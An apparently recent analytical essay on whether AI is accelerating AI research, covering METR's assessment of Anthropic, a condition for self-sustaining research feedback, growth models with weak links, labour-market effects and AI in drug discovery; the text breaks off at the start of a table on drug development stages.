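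Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. The argument is reasonable, but it would justify hiding the most important evidence in any assessment of this kind. McCandlish promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

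METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, but it does accept free model access and tokens from the companies it evaluates. A reader might suspect bias in either direction, since a fast-improving Anthropic attracts investors and alarms people who worry about AI. The result surprised METR's own staff, which counts in its favour. According to Zvi, the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

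METR names several ways the estimate could be wrong. AECI covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that progress on "messy" tasks may not have accelerated at all. Progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may also have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later rate look like an acceleration. But the estimate could be too low for future progress if Anthropic automates more of its research and speeds up again.

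METR's statement about training compute does not cover inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models. A company can speed up its research by running more agents for longer. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). If Anthropic's spending has grown similarly, some of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI is also an effect of higher spending. Better models make it worthwhile to run more agents, but Anthropic still has to pay for every additional hour, and this part of the acceleration would fade if the spending stopped growing.

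### Counting code and asking staff

Anthropic's own figures are more dramatic than METR's. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked for longer on their own. Anthropic adds that eight is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the number of lines doesn't measure their quality. The company also says that Claude leads 26% of its model research, but that figure doesn't measure how fast the research advances.

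Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much eight times as much code would increase research output. He finds that if a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he considered. The simplest model shows why the gain is much smaller than eightfold. Suppose 1% more code yields a third of a percent more research. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by the cube root of eight, which is two. But if Claude writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and research output rises by a factor of about 1.6. Kwa notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second human did.

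The largest estimates of productivity gains come from staff's own reports. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

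METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report, for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR (2026) also ran its own survey of technical workers, whose answers implied gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and warned that respondents have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately. Self-reported gains have clearly been rising, but their level is hard to interpret. If Anthropic's staff really did 12 times as much useful work, it would be odd for the company's models to improve only twice as fast, unless something other than staff time now limits most of the research.

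### When acceleration would sustain itself

None of these figures shows whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his co-authors derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

The analysis starts from algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. For example, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

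In the first case, only people do the research, and their number stays the same. Past discoveries may make new ones easier, by providing better tools, or harder, by using up the easy ideas. If a 1% rise in efficiency also raises the number of discoveries made each year by 1%, efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate. Growth speeds up if discoveries rise by more than 1% and slows down if they rise by less. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the response has been well below 1%, which is why steady progress has needed ever more researchers.

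AI adds another route by which efficiency feeds back into research. Efficiency rises by 1%, and then:

- the tools and ideas already available change the rate of discovery directly, by *a* percent;
- models become more capable, by *c* percent;
- more capable models raise the total research effort, by *e* percent for each percent of capability;
- more research effort raises the rate of discovery, by *b* percent for each percent of effort.

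Each of these letters is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. The effects along a chain multiply, and the two routes add up, so growth accelerates if

*a* + *b* × *e* × *c* > 1

Subtracting *a* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *a* (which is positive as long as past discoveries cannot sustain the acceleration alone) gives

*b* / (1 − *a*) × *e* × *c* > 1

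The condition is that the product of three terms must exceed 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. If the product is below 1, each round of improvement still helps the next, but by less and less, and growth slows once outside inputs stop growing.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion omits this condition. Even if AI took over all AI research, the product could still be below 1 if good ideas became scarce quickly enough.

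### Putting numbers into the condition

Cunningham and colleagues can estimate two of the three terms. They get the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which is valid when efficiency grows steadily. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Laboratory staff have grown two- to threefold a year and chips about 3.3-fold, so research effort has also roughly tripled each year. The growth rate is the natural logarithm of the annual multiple, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

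To estimate how capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, so each additional point multiplies capability by 2.72. Across models, each doubling of training compute comes with about 4.5 more points, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute.

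| Term | Estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Efficiency and research effort each triple every year |
| Response of research effort to capability (*e*) | Unknown | No study measures it directly |
| Response of capability to efficiency (*c*) | 6.5 | ECI scores compared with training compute |

The condition becomes 1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1, so acceleration sustains itself if *e* is above about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for acceleration to sustain itself, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

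As a rough check on *e*, the paper looks at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not found a clear benefit from AI in software engineering, and one influential study found that it slowed people down. Since then, the ECI score has risen by 16 points, to that of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold gain in productivity. If research effort also rose fourfold, then *e* is ln 4 / 16, or about 0.09, and the product is

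1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

On these figures, the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. The gain over those 16 points would have to be about 11.7-fold for the product to reach 1.

The Slack polls' average of 12 does not establish that Anthropic has reached the threshold, for two reasons. First, the polls concern later models, which are presumably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a larger lead requires a larger gain in productivity. A 24-point lead, for instance, would require a 40-fold gain. Second, the polls covered people's own work, while *e* concerns all research effort, including experiments that need chips. One estimate puts researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of training models. If labour has the same weight in research, a 12-fold gain for staff raises total research effort by a factor of only 2.3, and the product is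 0.34 even with a 16-point lead. By the same reasoning, the fourfold gain gives a product of about 0.19.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

They also suggest estimating *e* from laboratories' spending. They multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI models by a number that expresses how well a better model substitutes for more copies of a worse one. Older studies imply that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3, so a laboratory would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running models to bring *e* up to 0.15. There are almost no public data on this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

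Both approaches put the loop below the threshold, but the result is sensitive to the return to research. The value of 1 is based on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. That estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, and estimates that include later stages are higher. The next table changes only the return to research, so the fourfold gain stays the same.

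| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Product | Gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.56 | 11.7-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.64 | 8.7-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.18 | 3.2-fold |

The product is already above 1 with the highest estimate, from Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. That is probably too high, since the figure for the growth of research effort is out of date too. If running models took 5% of research spending and grew 100-fold in a year, the return to research in the table's top row would fall from 1 to 0.86. Still, the figure of 0.56 deserves little confidence, because one published estimate of algorithmic progress is enough to reverse the conclusion.

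The value of *e* is probably rising as well. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and an average since February 2025 hides any recent increase. *e* is above the threshold whenever research effort doubles over fewer than 4.5 ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining but could soon become so.

### Twice as fast is not the same as self-sustaining

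METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose growth in staff and chips would by itself raise a laboratory's best score by 10 points a year, and the product in the condition is 0.5. Those 10 points make research more productive, which adds 5 points. The 5 points add another 2.5, and so on. The total approaches 20 points a year and stays there as long as staff and chips keep growing at the same pace.

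In general, the loop eventually multiplies the speed of progress by 1 / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the product.

| Product (*p*) | Speed compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |

A doubling is about what one would expect from a loop with half the strength it needs to sustain itself, so the doubling alone is not evidence that the product has passed 1. This estimate is a simplification, because the full effect takes time to build up and METR compared Anthropic with its own recent past, when AI may already have helped a little.

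The table also shows why a weak loop is not necessarily reassuring. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the speed of progress doubles again, even though the loop still depends on outside inputs. Cotra's article is subtitled "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", but one doubling cannot show whether acceleration compounds. To find out, researchers would need to measure speed repeatedly while the growth of staff and computing power stays constant.

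Before METR's assessment, most forecasters thought a large acceleration unlikely. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) whether the growth rate of effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. AECI does not measure effective compute, so the near-doubling at Anthropic does not refute these forecasts, but anyone making the same forecast now would have reason to give a higher probability.

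### What could hold the loop back

The terms in the condition can fall as AI improves, because research needs several inputs and a shortage of one can make the others less useful. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. However, it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and said it was not confident in this conclusion. Zvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

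#### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test most ideas by training small models, which takes chips. Only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. If a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a day, an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could choose better experiments, but they couldn't run more than 100.

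How much a shortage of chips matters depends on whether good ideas can replace experiments. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked at how laboratories' use of staff and computing power varied with the relative prices of the two. If laboratories can easily replace one with the other, a shortage is a minor problem for automated researchers, but if not, it may stop the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

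A laboratory could learn more by giving its teams random amounts of staff and compute, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If they answered 10%, 60% and 100%, for example, compute would be the tighter limit.

#### Computing power for training

The benefit of a better algorithm may appear only in bigger models. *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic progress in pretraining was 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models. This is a problem for the calibration, which treats better algorithms and more compute as interchangeable.

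Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. With a training compute of 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. AI researchers could then make enormous progress on algorithms without making any model more capable.

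The same data also allow a more optimistic reading. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build large models. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on the chips they have, and automated researchers could help.

#### Parts of the work that AI cannot speed up

AI will probably improve some parts of training more than others, especially where results are easy to check. Suppose training has two parts that each use 50 units of compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls from 100 units to 55, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that part needed no compute at all, the gain would only be twofold. The same limit applied to AlphaEvolve's faster matrix-multiplication routine.

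Some parts also have natural limits. A program that uses a chip at 50% of its full speed can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates while AI works through the easier parts and then stalls until it can help with the harder ones. A spurt could meet their condition for self-sustaining acceleration while it lasted. METR's measurements cover about a year of faster progress, which is too short to tell a spurt from a lasting change.

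Human labour could become a similar bottleneck. If agents can write and run experiments but people still have to decide which ones are worth running, each additional agent brings less benefit than the last. How far AI can take over these decisions depends partly on its judgement. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview's research decisions beat those of human researchers 64% of the time.

#### Data

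Researchers disagree about how much algorithmic progress comes from better data. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), credits much of it to better data, such as more carefully filtered text. Filtering seems to be a one-time gain, because a laboratory cannot remove the same bad text twice. If Millidge is right, past growth in algorithmic efficiency is a poor guide to the future. Ho and colleagues (2024) argue instead that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, so that a shortage of data matters less over time.

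The data for later stages of training may be easier to expand. It includes practice environments, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score, and AI systems could help design these. The supply would then grow as AI improves, at least for tasks that a program can grade. Messy tasks would benefit less, so a lasting acceleration might be confined to narrow capabilities.

#### Money

Computing power can also grow, because a company with better models can earn more, buy more chips and train still better models. This financial loop falls outside the strict meaning of self-sustaining acceleration, but it could still keep progress accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula that adds such loops to the research loop. With the research loop at 0.56, the sum would reach 1 if each additional ECI point brought in about 7% more money for training compute and chip prices held steady.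 That is plausible for a single company whose revenue is growing quickly, but not for a whole economy.

The financial loop is slower than the research loop, because building a data centre takes far longer than writing a program. Much of the money also comes from investors, who pay for expected capabilities and can change their minds. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If spending on AI keeps growing faster than the economy, it will eventually reach the limit of what the economy can afford, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster too.

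## How much of the gain reaches the wider economy

Some economists expect AI to speed up growth across the economy through a second feedback loop. Better AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more computing power and generates more data, which improve AI further. The strength of this loop depends on how much a more capable model adds in hospitals, factories and shops, as well as in AI laboratories.

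### The loop through the economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive. They explain the model in a column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Suppose AI can do 20% of the tasks that workers used to do in every sector, including research. Each additional "AI worker" then raises output directly, by helping make goods and services, and indirectly, by helping invent things. Part of the extra output buys more chips, which run more AI workers and train better ones. AI workers also help design the next algorithms and chips.

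Growth becomes explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. That return depends on workers' share of income, on how quickly ideas get harder to find in fields such as algorithms and chip design, and on the share of tasks that AI performs. Davidson and colleagues took the first two from existing data. They calculate that if AI performs the same share of workers' tasks in every sector, the economy's steady growth rate doubles when that share reaches 8%, and growth becomes explosive at 13%. A task in chip research counts several times as much as a task in making final goods, because ideas have become harder to find much more slowly in chip design than elsewhere.

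In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and within six years the economy reaches a singularity, a date at which the equations give infinite output. A real economy would first hit some limit that the equations leave out. The column says an economy only just past the threshold might need many decades to reach a singularity. Anton Korinek, one of the column's four authors, did this research at the University of Virginia and now works at the Anthropic Institute.

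The 13% threshold depends on Davidson and colleagues' assumption that a 1% increase in the work AI does always raises total output by a fixed percentage, however much of that work there already is. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas economy. If AI's tasks make up 13% of production, a thousandfold increase in the work AI does multiplies total output by 1,000^0.13, or about 2.5. Another thousandfold increase multiplies it by 2.5 again, even if people do their own tasks no faster.

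Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, had already studied how much depends on this assumption. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, they found, growth explodes if

*v* × *r* / ((1 − *g*) × (1 − *a*)) > 1

Here *g* is the share of tasks in producing goods that machines perform, *r* is the same share in research, and *v* is the percentage by which output rises when technology improves by 1%. As in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, *a* is the effect of past discoveries on the rate of new ones. Suppose that *v* = 1 and that machines perform the same share of tasks in both activities. If past discoveries help a good deal (*a* = 0.5), growth explodes once machines do more than a third of the tasks. The threshold is a half if past discoveries neither help nor hinder (*a* = 0), and two thirds if they make new ones harder (*a* = −1). The 13% threshold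 seems to be lower partly because it counts only tasks that workers do today, not those that machines have already taken over.

Charles Jones's annotated copy of the work marks the last step of the original proof as wrong and credits the economist Phil Trammell with a correct one, so the result still holds.

If tasks are instead complements, every task is necessary and more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Aghion and colleagues show that machines must then perform all the tasks before growth can explode. A single jump in automation makes such an economy richer but does not change its long-run growth rate. Steady automation can raise that rate, because people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. For example, if 1,000 researchers share 100 tasks, each task has 10 people. When machines take over half the tasks, each remaining task has 20 people, and when machines take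 over half of those, each has 40.

Aghion and colleagues also consider an AI that improves itself until its intelligence explodes. If production still requires physical work, the direct effect on output could be modest. The effect would be far larger if the AI could also invent much faster ways of doing physical work, but their equations don't show whether it could.

### The slowest necessary step

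Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, describes how a slow step limits a job. If AI makes a share *s* of a job *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose a company needs ten days to produce a software update, eight to write the code and two to try it out with customers. If AI makes writing the code 10 times faster, that step takes 0.8 days and the whole job takes 2.8 days, which is about 3.6 times faster than before. Even if the code appeared instantly, the two days with customers would remain, so faster coding alone could never make the job more than 5 times faster. Going from 10 times faster coding to 100 times would save only about 17 more hours.

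The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to research. How much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. The same model could therefore do much more for software design than for cancer treatment.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) makes the argument for the whole economy, calling the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". A desktop computer today has 100 million times the transistors people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. American growth rates have stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet.

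Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise growth above 2%, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. The dangers could arrive sooner, since breaking one link can be enough to do great damage. Someone could use a model with superhuman programming skills to attack the financial system long before the same model makes most people noticeably richer.

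Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, reports some rough numbers from a later version. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so even free and unlimited software would add only a little to output. In one illustrative calculation, GDP rises by 19% if AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs.

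Results like these depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. A Cobb-Douglas economy has *σ* = 1, and lower values mean weaker links. If AI makes a share *s* of the economy's inputs unlimited and everything else stays fixed, the standard formula multiplies output by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

| Share that becomes unlimited | Output if *σ* = 0.2 | Output if *σ* = 0.5 | Output if *σ* = 1 |
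|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.02 times | No limit |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 2 times | No limit |
| 80% | 1.5 times | 5 times | No limit |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 20 times | No limit |

The column for *σ* = 0.5 gives the same limits as Amdahl's law. In the formula, unlimited cognitive labour raises output by 19% when *σ* = 0.2 and doubles it when *σ* = 0.5. Economists who agree about what AI will be able to do can therefore disagree greatly about its effect on growth.

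### Two simulations that disagree

The table holds everything except AI fixed, but in practice automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) includes this loop in a model with weak links and fits the model to American data.

Jones and Tonetti find that most past productivity growth came from moving tasks to machines, which improve faster than people do. For any given task, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. But better machines were of limited use without new tasks to take over. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, while existing machines kept getting better at the tasks they already performed, American businesses would have lost 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital)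 that they achieved by 2023.

If AI continues this pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In a more extreme version, AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast. Growth then explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". They also warn in their draft that the numbers may change. They don't assume in either version that AI suddenly becomes able to do all research on AI, the scenario that most interests people who expect an intelligence explosion.

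Davidson and colleagues accept that in an economy with weak links, a growing stock of AI workers would add less and less to output, because the tasks that only people can do would hold it back. But they also show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this effect. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI can take over the remaining human tasks before they become the limit on output. Past automation is the best available evidence about this, though it mostly involved machines that people had to design separately for each task. A general-purpose model might spread faster, at least in work done at a computer.

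### Better algorithms without better everything else

AI could also get much better at improving AI without getting much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, the skills that help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, the skills that produce economic value. The research loop depends only on the narrow ones, so a model that finds faster ways to train its successor strengthens the loop even if it is no better at running a warehouse or settling an insurance claim.

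Progress in narrow capabilities accelerates if the strength of the research loop, including the direct effect of past discoveries, is above 1. Progress in broad capabilities accelerates only if the total is still above 1 after adding the percentage change in their response to better algorithms for each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency. If the loop has a strength of 1.2 but this response shrinks by 0.3% for each 1% rise, the total is 0.9, so progress in algorithms keeps speeding up while progress in broad capabilities slows down.

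The wider economy's response might shrink because of a shortage of data. A model can get unlimited practice at writing fast code because a program can check whether new code runs faster, but no program can quickly check whether a company chose the right supplier or a school adopted the right reading course. Cunningham and colleagues point out that computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, so the skills AI systems need to improve one another may be among the easiest for them to acquire. Anthropic's Model 2 barely beat its predecessor on a general index but did much better on a test of research work, which may be an early sign of a gap between research skills and other skills.

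Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the division between narrow and broad is a simplification. Much of mathematics and programming is easy to check, so even a narrow acceleration would affect the real economy, though very unevenly. Narrow skills might also eventually carry over to other work. If they didn't, the economic loop would stay weak because businesses would have little reason to pay for the improvements, though a laboratory could keep going for a while on investors' money.

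### Evidence from software and other businesses

Software is the best place to look for early gains, since AI is good at programming and programmers adopted it early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Using records of which AI tools each developer used, they compared the activity of users with that of similar developers who did not use the tools. Autocomplete, which suggests the next bit of code, raised coding activity by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

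Much less of this gain reached users. Demirer and colleagues report that the 180% increase in coding activity came with 50% more projects and only 30% more releases, the finished versions that developers make available. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of why. If AI makes coding 2.8 times faster and the whole process 1.3 times faster, coding was originally about 36% of the work. By that estimate, even instant coding would raise releases by at most about 56% unless other parts of the process also sped up.

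Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, so AI is a poor replacement for the human part of the work. They also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. The new apps may therefore have added little to the economy, though this could also reflect a delay, because a new product takes time to find customers.

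Across the developers in the study, each 1% increase in coding activity went with about 0.25% more releases. At that rate, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per engineer would produce about 1.7 times as many releases. Research is a different product from an app, but this result is close to the range of 1.6 to 2 from Thomas Kwa's simplest model.

The measured effect is smaller still for businesses in general. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, mostly between November 2025 and January 2026. The American, British and German central banks helped recruit them. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of the executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% said the same of employment. The executives themselves used AI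 for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

They expected more from the next three years:

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Change |
|---|---|
| Productivity, all four countries | +1.4% |
| Productivity, United States only | +2.25% |
| Output | +0.8% |
| Employment | −0.7% |

A productivity gain of 1.4% over three years is a little under half a percentage point a year. That would be a real improvement for countries where productivity has long grown slowly, but it is far from explosive growth. Roughly half of the gain would come from employing fewer people rather than producing more.

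Executives know their own firms well, but they may not notice small gains or be able to separate the effect of AI from other changes. The survey also ended before the newest models existed. Because it covered only existing firms, it would miss AI's largest effects if those come from new companies that organise their work around it.

Economists' forecasts vary even more than executives' answers. In the research that Yotzov and colleagues review, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimate that generative AI alone could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who dispute some of Acemoglu's choices of data, estimate a gain of 0.7 points a year in total factor productivity, according to Jones and Tonetti. Per year, the highest estimate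 is more than 20 times the lowest, though they do not all measure the same thing. Acemoglu's method adds up the savings on tasks that AI can take over, so it was not designed to capture the effect of AI that keeps inventing better versions of itself.

### Who gains, and what a fast change costs workers

Weak links slow growth, but they also raise the value of the people who do the remaining work. In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers write reports and 100 care for patients. Each group produces half the value, and the elasticity of substitution between reports and care is 0.5. AI then takes over the reports and produces ten times as many.

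| | Before | After, if nobody changes jobs | After, if the report writers become carers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 182 | 333 |
| Income of AI's owners | 0 | 17 | 56 |
| Pay per carer (before = 100) | 100 | 331 | 278 |
| Pay per former report writer (before = 100) | 100 | 0 | 278 |

Reports become so plentiful that they are worth little, while care stays scarce. If nobody changes jobs, the carers' pay more than triples and the report writers lose all of theirs. If the writers can retrain, everyone earns more than before and total output is far higher. Most of the harm from the transition therefore depends on how quickly people can change jobs. Real workers need time and money to retrain, and some live far from the available jobs or are close to retirement.

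The speed of AI's progress also affects how much time workers have to adjust, which growth models usually leave out. If AI takes over report writing over 30 years, many writers will retire and fewer young people will train for the job. If it takes three years, nearly all of the writers will need to find other work at once. The carers' gains are not permanent either, since AI and robots may eventually learn to do their work too. Once machines perform every task, no scarce human work remains to support wages, and income depends on who owns the machines or on what governments redistribute.

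So far, the effects on jobs are small overall but noticeable for some groups. Yotzov and colleagues discuss a study of American payroll records from 2025 that estimated that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of people aged 22 to 25 by 16% in the most exposed occupations. Another study they discuss found that ChatGPT lowered demand for freelance writing and translation by 20% to 50% and raised demand for machine-learning programmers by 24%. A Danish study found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or employment as of 2024. These results can all be true because a firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone or changing its total payroll much.

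The executives' forecast of a 0.7% fall in employment amounts to about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. The forecast covers only existing firms, and executives were not asked to allow for the jobs created when people have more money to spend. Employees in the United States expect employment at their own firms to rise by 0.5%, so if the executives are right, many workers will have had little reason to prepare.

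Some gains would not appear in these figures. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more to people than any effect on growth, and GDP is a poor measure of an additional decade of healthy life. People who lose income to automation could also benefit from better health if they can afford the treatments.

### What removing supervision would add

No study isolates how removing supervision affects productivity or growth. The surveys cover AI in general, and the growth models track who performs each task but don't separate doing the work from approving it. A proper test would give two groups of firms the same model, goals and computing budget, and require human approval in only one group.

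The GitHub study comes closest to measuring how much output is lost to supervision, because its tools need different amounts of attention. Moving from interactive to autonomous agents raised coding activity from 2.4 to 2.8 times its original level, a gain of about 17%. But the 17% is not an estimate of that loss, because the two kinds of agent can also differ in quality, and developers who use autonomous agents may still check everything before a release.

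Amdahl's law implies that removing human approvals speeds up a project more when the rest of the work is faster. Suppose approvals take up 10% of the time in a project. Removing them would make the project at most 1.1 times faster. If AI then does the other 90% of the work ten times faster, the approvals take up more than half of the remaining time, and removing them would make the project 2.1 times faster. A company's incentive to drop human approval thus grows as its AI improves, even if the approvals take no longer than before. This calculation counts only time, not the harm from any mistakes that the approvals would have caught.

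## Medicine: faster discovery, slow trials and clinical expertise

Tests and approvals take up most of the time between an idea and a treatment, and few people would want to drop them. How much AI can speed up medicine therefore depends on laboratories, patients and regulators as well as on how fast the models improve.

### A century of progress in ten years

The boldest prediction comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he says he thinks AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. That would include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer and perhaps doubling the human lifespan to 150. He calls this educated guesswork and expects many details to be wrong.

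Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists. By this he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and directs laboratory equipment or people through a computer. It would run as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, has them carried out and invents new methods, rather than a tool for analysing data.

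He argues that a handful of discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Examples are genome sequencing and CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. He believes that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many could also have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Because most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, AI could pursue many at once.

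This evidence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. Scientists who make one big discovery also attract more money and better students, which helps them make the next. A failure of imagination also can't fully explain the 25 years before CRISPR editing, because researchers first had to do experiments to find out that the DNA between the repeats came from viruses, show that it protected bacteria, and identify the RNA molecules involved. Some of these steps depended on the one before.

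Amodei accepts that such delays limit how much AI can speed up research. Cells take time to grow, biological data are noisy, and some experiments can't start until others finish, so he is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year.

### From an idea to a patient

*How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010) estimates how long a typical new drug spends at each stage after researchers choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. The table adds what AI can contribute and who checks the result.

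| Stage | Typical time | What AI can do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
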